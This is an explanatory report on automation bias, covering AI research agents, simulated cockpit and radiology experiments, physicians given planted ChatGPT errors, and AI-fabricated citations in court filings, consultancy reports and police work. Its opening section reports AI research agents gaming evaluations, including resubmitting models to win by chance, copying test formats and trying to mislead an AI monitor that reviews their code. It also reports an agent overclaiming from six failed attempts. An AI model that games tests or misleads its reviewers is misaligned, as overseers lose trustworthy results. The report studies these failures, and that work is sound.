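The faults were in what the agents chose to do and what they concluded. One agent had to find a way to detect when the data given to a certain type of model no longer matches what the model was built to handle. It tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a huge leap. Six failures are some evidence that a problem is hard but very weak evidence that nobody can solve it. The other agent tested its ideas on a few traits that looked hand-picked.

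AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults, including the unsupported inference from six failures. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But it listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether that reviewer can recognise a good paper, because both papers were bad and it might reject everything.

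Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the team were also already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. When the team repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol, they found many of the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, got much better results. Their agents looked for ways to train small models out of ten bad habits, such as deceiving people or agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each habit, three to five public tests scored the trained model by how much of the gap to a perfect score it had closed:

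(new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share closed across the tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. If a method closes half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, its ordinary average is 33% but its geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore could not succeed by doing well only on the easiest test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and they hid one test from the agents.

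On all ten habits, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The selected methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven habits for which the humans proposed one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not call this a fair contest. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, a selection that favours lucky results.

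Even though the targets were measured, the researchers did not rely on scores alone. One AI monitor read each method's code before it could run and checked it against three rules, including a ban on using test data. Another compared the code with a short paper that the agent had to write before seeing any results. After the runs, a further check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent had submitted the same model again to try for a better score by chance. In others, it had copied the format of the tests or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result.

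These inspections were much easier than Nguyen's. The question "Did the code use test data?" has a definite answer, and people had written the rule in advance. A monitor can apply that rule 1,601 times because doing so does not take months of thought about the subject. However, the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it might miss what the agents missed. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that their findings may not extend to research without such tests.

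Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what evidence would settle a question, and that is also the hard part of the housing analysis. The director could make her problem more like the one Chen and colleagues set by running a trial that sends reminders to randomly chosen tenants, with the measure of success chosen before it starts. If she needs an answer before a trial could finish, someone who understands study design has to inspect how the system got the 12%.

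## How often do professionals accept wrong advice from a machine?

A statistician hired by the housing charity to inspect the 12% will help only if he disagrees with the system when it is wrong. He may know enough to find an error and still miss it. Psychologists first studied automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice too readily, in simulated cockpits. More recent experiments have tested for it in radiologists and in doctors who use chatbots.

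### Mistakes in a simulated cockpit

Aircraft have computers that monitor the flight systems, warn of problems and suggest what to do. A pilot who relies on one makes an omission error if she misses a problem because the computer did not flag it, and a commission error if she follows its wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. The same experiment appears to be the first study in *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press.

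The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka told the students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map never did, so anyone who checked the instruments could have avoided both kinds of error. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events on average, compared with 3% for students without it. Students followed the aid's wrong instructions 65% of the time. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

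These students underestimated the aid but still did not check it when it mattered. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

The students with the aid nevertheless did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the 12 that it got wrong. At those rates, the overall benefit would disappear if the aid failed on about one event in five. This assumes that all mistakes are equally serious, but in a real cockpit one missed warning could matter more than hundreds of routine successes.

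Skitka considered two explanations for commission errors. People may act on the advice without looking at anything else, or they may look at the other evidence and discount it. A reminder to check could help in the first case but would do little in the second.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that both novices and experts show automation bias, that it can affect teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

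### Radiologists and planted errors

Researchers usually measure automation bias by planting wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors reading breast images, counted a response as biased if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. But some of the trainees might have made the same mistake without any advice, so to measure the advice's effect, a researcher also needs to know how people do on the same cases without it.

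Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
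|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the advice was correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see almost no benefit from experience. When the advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time.

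The table does not show exactly how often the radiologists accepted wrong advice. Anyone who accepts a wrong category gives a wrong answer, so the inexperienced readers accepted it at most 80% of the time and the very experienced at most 55%. The true rates are probably lower, because readers also make other mistakes. Suppose an inexperienced reader would have got 70% of the 12 mammograms right unaided. If she accepted the wrong suggestion 72% of the time and judged the other 28% for herself, she would be right in about 20% of cases (0.28 × 0.7), which is close to the measured figure. But every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how the readers would have done without one.

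In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) also points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient depended on the readings. It is hard to tell whether the high error rate made radiologists more or less likely to accept wrong advice. They may become suspicious when mistakes are frequent, and stop looking for them when they appear only once in several hundred cases. Sánchez seems right to treat the experiment as good evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as an estimate of how often they accept it in ordinary screening.

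In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations. Some annotations marked harmless features as aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly annotated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times.

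Without the AI, inexperienced readers were already suspicious of 11 of the 30 harmless scans, so the AI was responsible for about 12 of their 23 false alarms. The very experienced readers showed no sign of being swayed, but their 30 readings, probably from three people, are too few to show that experts are not influenced by wrong advice.

Radiologists also make omission errors. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 screening examinations, with and without AI prompts. On cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked less often and for less time when the AI had missed something. People may miss what the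 machine missed because they do not look for it, which fits Skitka's first explanation, at least for omission errors. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a set of examinations with many AI errors.

Radiologists can still do better overall with AI than without it, as the students did with their aid. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each mammogram in the usual way. Cancers found between screenings, which include those the radiologists had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). A hospital needs both this trial of a system that is usually right and the experiments with planted errors, which show what happens when the system is wrong, because even with a benefit on average there may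 be a group of patients whose cancers both the AI and the radiologist overlook.

### Doctors who had been warned

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

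Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians scored the reasoning and diagnoses without knowing which group each answer came from.

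| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These are averages over all six cases, including three in which both groups received the same good advice. If the planted errors had no effect on those three and all six cases were about equally hard, physicians who saw the errors chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the three cases with errors, compared with about 90% in the other group. The errors would then have caused a wrong diagnosis in nearly three in ten of those cases.

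That would be better than the radiologists did, though the tasks were very different. The physicians could look things up elsewhere, and only about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians who never opened the recommendations could not be misled by them, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

The trial shows that accepting wrong advice remained a substantial problem after 20 hours of training. It does not show whether the training helped, because every physician had received it, and untrained physicians might have done worse. Other researchers have tried to reduce the problem with warning cues and, in radiology, explanations.

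Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised the more basic objection that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source, rather than automation bias in particular. A physician who gets a wrong diagnosis from a senior colleague or a bad textbook may well do worse too.

Sánchez cites a 2021 experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell to a similar extent in both cases. People may give advice too much weight when they are unsure, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

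The trial by Qazi and colleagues also had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice. If the physicians would have scored 85% on their own, the wrong advice caused the whole difference. If they would have scored 75%, most of the difference came from the first group getting more good advice than the second.

Researchers could settle this by giving each physician some cases with no advice, some with correct advice and some with wrong advice, and randomly labeling the advice as coming from an AI system or a colleague. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 20 points under either label, physicians accept advice too readily, but not because it comes from a machine. If it lowers accuracy by 30 points under the AI label and 20 under the colleague label, the extra 10 points are automation bias in the strict sense. Also including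 physicians who had not had the training would show whether the training helped.

Even if the objection is right, wrong AI advice still harms the patient. An AI system can also offer an opinion on every case within seconds, whereas a busy doctor consults a colleague about only a few. But if the problem is advice in general, making doctors write down their own diagnosis first may do more good than teaching them how language models work.

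Doctors can also underuse good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases with conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. The doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

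A low rate of accepting wrong advice does not by itself show that a reviewer is doing well. A reviewer who ignored the machine completely would never accept wrong advice, but would also disregard all of its correct advice.

### A trial with real patients

Doctors may behave differently with a real patient than with written cases and planted errors. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, ran a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients first spent about three and a half minutes answering a chatbot's questions on a phone, some with help from staff. The chatbot then wrote a report for the specialist with the patient's history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists received only the age and sex of the remaining patients.

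The specialists spent about 15 seconds on each chatbot report. Consultations with patients who had used the chatbot on their own averaged 3.1 minutes, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who had not used it. Both patients and doctors rated the experience as better.

Tao and colleagues then checked whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. They trained a program to tell doctors' notes on patients who had used the chatbot from notes on patients who had not, and the program did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences between the two groups in the history, examination, diagnoses, tests or treatments that the doctors recorded. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote.

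The trial suggests that doctors did not copy the report wholesale, but its design made copying difficult. Doctors saw the report on the patient's phone, which was meant to stop them pasting it into their notes. The trial provides much less evidence about whether they accepted wrong advice, because a doctor can adopt a mistaken diagnosis and record it in her own words. If the chatbot misled doctors in only a few cases, a comparison of all the notes could easily miss the effect.

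The comparison of individual reports with the doctors' notes is also hard to interpret. The chatbot and the doctor agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases. Across history, diagnosis and tests, they disagreed in 2.8% to 5.7% of cases. Where they neither agreed nor disagreed, the doctor had left that part of the note blank. Rare disagreement could mean that the chatbot was nearly always right, or that doctors tended to accept its suggestions. Doctors did pay attention to those suggestions, since 63 of the 111 specialists named the preliminary diagnoses among the chatbot's most useful features.

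Researchers could find out more by following the patients until later tests confirmed their diagnoses. For cases the chatbot got wrong, they could then check whether doctors who read its report made the same mistake more often than doctors who saw similar patients without a report. Tao and colleagues did not test wrong advice separately, so their trial does not contradict the experiments that did.

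### What expertise changes

In both imaging experiments, experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often. They also cite a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations made the professionals less accurate than they were without help.

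Experience does not always protect people, however. In one of Mosier's aviation studies, more experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors. A veteran may know what a faulty reading looks like and still not check the gauge, perhaps because the automation has been right for years. An expert can recognise the wrong advice that leads to a commission error, but when the machine misses a problem, nothing prompts her to look for it.

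People also defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to confirm independently, according to Liu and colleagues. Sánchez suggests that this may explain why AI has helped more with mammograms and colonoscopies than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can look at a spot that a system marks on an image, but checking a proposed diagnosis for a complicated illness takes much the same reasoning as reaching one from scratch. This is the verification dilemma that Relins and Birks described in policing. Sánchez presents the explanation as an untested hypothesis, but it fits the trial results fairly well.

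*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) describes a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, sometimes with a suggestion from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

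The pattern is plausible, since someone who has seen AI work well a few times has reason to trust it but has seen little of how it fails. It suggests that a short introduction to AI could make a reviewer more trusting without making her better at spotting errors. But the participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task. The experiment also compared people who already differed in their experience of AI and may have differed in other ways, so it does not show what a training course would do. The 20 hours of training in Pakistan also had a different purpose, which was to teach physicians to criticise the output.

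The safest inference for a manager is that subject expertise helps protect against wrong advice when the expert can check the advice and does. That protection may weaken over time if relying on AI erodes the expert's skill.

### Reviewers from outside the field

A layperson is in a worse position than anyone in these experiments with planted errors. The inexperienced radiologists could read mammograms and got about 80% right when the advice was correct. The students in the cockpit simulation were novices, but each had an accurate gauge and knew what a red zone meant. The housing director has no similar way to see that the system compared the wrong groups of tenants.

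Shekar and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, showed 300 laypeople answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some, and a language model had written the others. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into more and less accurate groups. The participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's, and they rated even the less accurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors'.

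*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders et al., 2025) describes three experiments on legal advice with 288 people in all. When participants did not know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on a language model's than on a lawyer's. They did better than chance when asked to tell the two apart. The experiments did not measure how often people accept legal advice that is wrong.

The medical ratings are the more worrying result for a lay reviewer. Her review is useful only if she rejects wrong work more often than right work. If she finds inaccurate answers as convincing as accurate ones, she cannot do that by reading the answers, however sceptical she is.

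There is very little evidence on how people like the director perform in practice. In the medical and legal studies, participants rated advice or said whether they would act on it, which is different from signing off an analysis that an organisation will spend money on. They also had little reason or opportunity to make checks that might have helped, such as opening the sources or trying a case with a known answer.

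Even among professionals, the research covers only a few kinds of work. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, notes that the controlled experiments on imaging come from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology. No comparable experiment has yet tested sonographers by giving them deliberately wrong AI suggestions while they scan a patient. Researchers cannot yet say how often sonographers accept wrong advice, even though they work in a field closely related to radiology, so the 80% figure for inexperienced radiologists is a poor guide to what a charity director would do with a statistical report.

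## What went wrong in law firms, consultancies, police and courts?

In the experiments, researchers planted errors and counted how many people noticed them. The known failures involving court filings and police reports are only those that somebody happened to discover, so they cannot show how often professionals accept wrong output. They do show where particular checks failed.

The table asks the same four questions about six cases. The last one involved ordinary accounting software, not AI.

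| Case | Who reviewed the output? | Could a layperson have caught the error? | Did anyone make that check? | Who found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Flycatcher* brief, New York | The lawyer who filed it, using AI tools | Yes, by looking up the cases | No | Another defendant's lawyer |
| Injury case, Louisiana | A law clerk, on the first draft only | Yes, by searching for the quotations | Not on the final draft | The judge |
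| Sullivan & Cromwell motion, New York | The firm's lawyers | Some of the errors | Not properly | The opposing law firm |
| Deloitte report, Australia | Deloitte, then a government department | Yes, by looking up the references | Apparently not | A university academic |
| West Midlands Police assessment, England | Police officers, then a safety committee | Yes, by looking up a football fixture | No | Journalists and MPs |
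| Post Office prosecutions, UK | Investigators, prosecutors and courts | Not the software fault, but the lack of other evidence | Seldom | Sub-postmasters, journalists and experts |

### Fourteen cases that did not exist

Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of many sellers that the toy company Flycatcher had sued in New York over trademarks and stolen goods. In June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claim. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist, and several others were real but did not contain the words he quoted.

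Joel MacMull noticed the errors, although he represented another defendant who also wanted the claim dismissed. Two days after the filing, he emailed Feldman a list of them. Feldman asked him to check a corrected draft, but MacMull refused and told the court.

At a hearing in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Feldman explained how he had checked the brief. He had found cases through Google, run some of the arguments through vLex (a research service with AI features), put the brief through a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then run it through AI once more. He suggested that these checks had introduced the errors. In her February 2026 decision, Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected this explanation and concluded that AI had invented the cases and that Feldman had never verified them. On either account, nobody read the cases before he filed the brief. The case is weak evidence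 about what three rounds of AI review can achieve, because they may not have happened as he described.

A layperson could have caught the invented cases by typing each citation into a legal database. In a later brief, Feldman cited a supposed ruling on deceptive business practices and the appeal that followed it. One citation led to a dispute about pet shops and the other to a criminal appeal, mismatches that take little legal knowledge to spot.

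Feldman said he had given up his subscription to a large legal database because of the cost. He knew of a bar association library where he could have used one, but said he had not had time to go. Haste may explain the first brief. Automation bias may also explain it, if he really believed the AI tools' changes were corrections.

Neither explains what Feldman did next. The judge ordered him to justify himself, and he replied with a quotation he attributed to *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 ruling that made fake AI citations notorious. The quotation came from an article about that ruling. Then he filed the brief with the pet-shop citation. Failla found that he either knew his citations were probably false or deliberately avoided finding out, which is bad faith. Someone with automation bias believes the machine, but Feldman kept filing despite strong reasons not to believe it.

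Judge Failla entered judgment against Affable without deciding whether its arguments were sound. Affable lost the case because its lawyer had not checked his own work, which Affable presumably could not check itself.

### Checking the first draft but not the last

A smaller case in Louisiana is a better example of automation bias. A lawyer used Anthropic's Claude to write a motion in a personal injury case, and a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), he believed the corrected version was accurate. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the rulings cited or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

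The clerk's check worked, but the lawyer treated it as a check on the finished document even though Claude had since rewritten part of it. He had just learned that Claude invented quotations, yet he trusted it to supply the replacements. This is the same kind of commission error that Skitka's students made, and repeating the clerk's check on the new draft would have prevented it.

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in the United States, had far more resources. In April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Legal Cheek (2026) reports that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed some authorities and cited a case that did not exist. On 18 April Sullivan & Cromwell sent the judge a letter of apology with a list of the mistakes, admitting that they included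 AI hallucinations. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the firm reviewed its other filings in the matter and found no more errors that it blamed on AI.

The firm had protocols that should have prevented this, but it told the judge that it had not followed them or properly reviewed the citations, as Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports. Its standard review before filing also missed the errors, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors caused by AI hallucinations*. A layperson could have found the misquotations by checking the Bankruptcy Code, and a search would have exposed the invented case. Finding the misdescribed authorities required a lawyer's knowledge, which the firm's hundreds of lawyers had.

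It is unclear why they failed. They may have rushed, since an emergency motion leaves little time, or each person who handled the document may have assumed that somebody else had opened the sources. The firm's public explanation is consistent with both possibilities, and with automation bias.

Sullivan & Cromwell is also not typical. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked at 114 cases involving lawyers and found that about 90% of the firms were solo practices or small. Such firms may have fewer people to check a brief and less money for databases. But they may also make up much of the profession in the courts concerned, so the 90% does not show that small firms are more likely than large ones to make these mistakes.

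### Thousands of cases but no failure rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented content. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. He counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 by then in the fourth.

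Other reports from 2026 suggest rapid growth. Legal Reader (2026), using the same database, gives 574 American cases for the first half of the year, more than the 526 in all of 2025.

These figures are compatible, because most of the 2025 cases came late in the year. The database grew from 149 cases in early June 2025 to 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Ochsner reports in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that the rate had reached five or six new cases a day by December. The first half of 2026 brought 897 cases, which is about what five a day would produce in six months. So six months of 2026 could exceed the whole of 2025 even though the daily rate had stopped rising.

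The fall since then is probably real but smaller than it looks, because Charlotin keeps finding older cases. On 12 October the database listed 2,184 cases, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. The database gained 150 more over the next six weeks, but only 117 of all its cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older. The third-quarter figure may still rise.

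Charlotin credits the decline largely to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, since newer models that search a legal database should invent fewer cases. But Charlotin's database counts decisions in which a court discussed the problem. If judges grow tired of fake citations and ignore them, the count will fall even if the filings don't improve.

Nobody knows how many failures the database misses. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) gives three reasons to think it misses many. Courts and opponents probably overlook a lot of invented material, judges don't always mention what they find, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings seldom appear in the databases researchers search. Charlotin says he does not track all fake citations.

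We also don't know how many court filings people have used AI for. The 2,334 bad ones would be about one in 200 if the total were 500,000, but about one in 2,000 if it were five million. The database therefore can't settle the disagreement between Charlotin, who thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, and Langham (2026), who calls them a recurring systemic problem in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*.

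Of the 1,492 American cases that Vaquill AI counted in October, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Judges and expert witnesses account for a few. Langham counted four American cases from January to late July 2026 in which a judge was responsible.

People without a lawyer are in the housing director's position, and many use AI because they cannot afford an expert. Lack of knowledge is often a better explanation for their mistakes than automation bias. Someone who has never heard that a chatbot can invent a court ruling has no reason to check for invented rulings, although she could easily find them if she did.

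### What a layperson can find in a legal brief

The company LawDistrict sorted 3,609 documented errors in American filings by type. According to Legal Reader, 53% were citations to cases that do not exist, 20% were false quotations, and 26% were misrepresentations of real cases.

Looking up a case takes a few minutes and no legal training. A reviewer can catch a false quotation by opening the ruling and searching for the quoted words. These two checks would have caught 73% of the errors if every ruling had been available to the reviewer.

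Misrepresented cases are harder to catch. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for something it does not support will pass an automated citation check, and that a quick skim may even confirm that it concerns a related area of law. Suppose an AI system tells the housing director that a landlord must give 60 days' notice before raising the rent, and cites a real ruling. She finds the sentence in the ruling, but it is part of the judge's summary of the tenant's argument, which the judge rejects ten pages later. A careful layperson who reads to the end may notice this. The director will have more trouble if the judge accepted the argument for a type of tenancy that her charity does not offer, or if a higher court has since overturned the ruling.

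The 73% probably overstates how much a layperson would catch, because errors get into the database only if somebody notices them, and invented cases are the easiest to notice. The mix of errors may also be changing. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If AI systems invent fewer cases but misdescribe as many real ones, the number of reported failures will fall and the remaining errors will be harder for a lay reviewer to find.

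In litigation, a lawyer on the other side gets a copy of the brief, knows the law and is paid to attack it. Opposing counsel caught the Sullivan & Cromwell errors within about ten days. The housing charity's analysis has no such protection, and neither does most consultancy or police work.

### A consultant's references

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a Deloitte review of the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who do not meet the conditions for their benefits. The department had paid about A$440,000 for the review, which cited academic works that do not exist and attributed a quotation to a Federal Court judge who never wrote it.

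Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors. The report attributed a book to one of his colleagues, and he knew her work well enough to doubt at once that she had written it. A layperson would not have been suspicious but could have searched for the title. Neither Deloitte nor the department seems to have done so before publication.

The department published a corrected version in October, with a disclosure that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for part of the work. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That may be right, but if removing the invented sources made no difference to the conclusions, the sources had never supported them, and a reader who had relied on the sources was misled about how strong the evidence was.

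Nobody outside Deloitte can tell whether its staff looked at the references and believed them or never looked. Incentives seem to matter more here than automation bias. A client pays a consultancy for its judgement, partly because the client cannot easily judge the work, and few clients read the footnotes. An invented reference does the firm no harm unless somebody outside finds it. The refund was a modest form of liability, and liability worked well in the credence-goods experiment. But the refund depended on an academic happening to read the report and recognise a name.

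KPMG, another large consultancy, had a problem similar to Deloitte's with a report on AI. Hale (2026) describes it in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations*.

### A football match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend its match at Aston Villa the following month. West Midlands Police had given the group a risk assessment that cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

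Anyone could have caught this by looking up the fixture, but neither the officers who prepared the assessment nor the committee that relied on it did so. The mistake came out after the decision, when journalists and MPs examined the police's reasons.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a web search. He learned only after the claim had become a national controversy that Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had produced it, and in January 2026 he wrote to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee to correct what he had said. A reviewer who doesn't know that a claim came from an AI system won't think to make the checks that AI output needs.

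Automation bias may explain how the match got into the assessment, since an officer who copied it from Copilot without looking it up made a commission error. It is a weaker explanation for why nobody removed it. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the affair and found that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. The assessment also overstated the disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024, but the force attributed that account to Dutch police, not AI.

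People check evidence less carefully when it supports the conclusion they want. Training officers to distrust Copilot might have removed the imaginary match, but the exaggerated account of Amsterdam would have remained, and the committee would probably have made the same decision. Assigning someone to argue against the ban would have been a better remedy.

### The Post Office and its computer

The most damaging case involved accounting software, not AI. From 1999 the UK Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon system in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches, and their contracts made them responsible for losses. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money and often prosecuted. Over about 16 years, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, mostly for theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office itself brought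 about 700 of the prosecutions.

In 2019, after more than 500 sub-postmasters had sued, the High Court established that Horizon had faults that could create shortfalls where no money was missing. It also found that the early version was not remotely robust. Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts from outside the branch, which the Post Office had denied for years.

Like the director's 12%, a shortfall on the screen may be an accurate copy of what is in the system without showing what caused it. The cause could be theft, but it could also be a customer given too much change, a mistyped deposit or a software fault. If, in a year, 10 of 10,000 branches have a shortfall because of theft and another 20 have one because of a software fault, two-thirds of the people with a shortfall are innocent. This is true even though the software works properly in 99.8% of branches, which sounds like good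 evidence against anyone who blames it.

A prosecutor could have asked where the money had gone, even though no layperson could have found the faults in Horizon's code. The Post Office charged Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, with theft over a shortfall of about £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. She mortgaged her house to repay money she had never taken, then pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid the theft charge and a likely prison sentence.

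As a second check, which needed no computing, the Post Office could have counted the sub-postmasters with clean records who had reported shortfalls they could not explain. Each sub-postmaster saw only one branch, and many later recalled the helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem. In 2009 *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven, and others recognised their own experiences in them. Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, organised the campaign that led to the court case.

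English law made the missing check easier to overlook. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it does not. The presumption saves time when nobody seriously doubts the computer, but sub-postmasters found it very hard to rebut because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs they needed. Courts were reluctant to order a search for those records without some sign of a fault, which sub-postmasters could not show without the records.

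Automation bias may well have affected investigators and juries in the early years, when Horizon was new and most branches balanced, but it cannot explain what came later. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for it had known of bugs and not disclosed them. People who had already been convicted did not learn of this advice until about seven years later. The Post Office also had money and its reputation at stake, because admitting that Horizon was unreliable would have called into question both the convictions and the sums it had collected.

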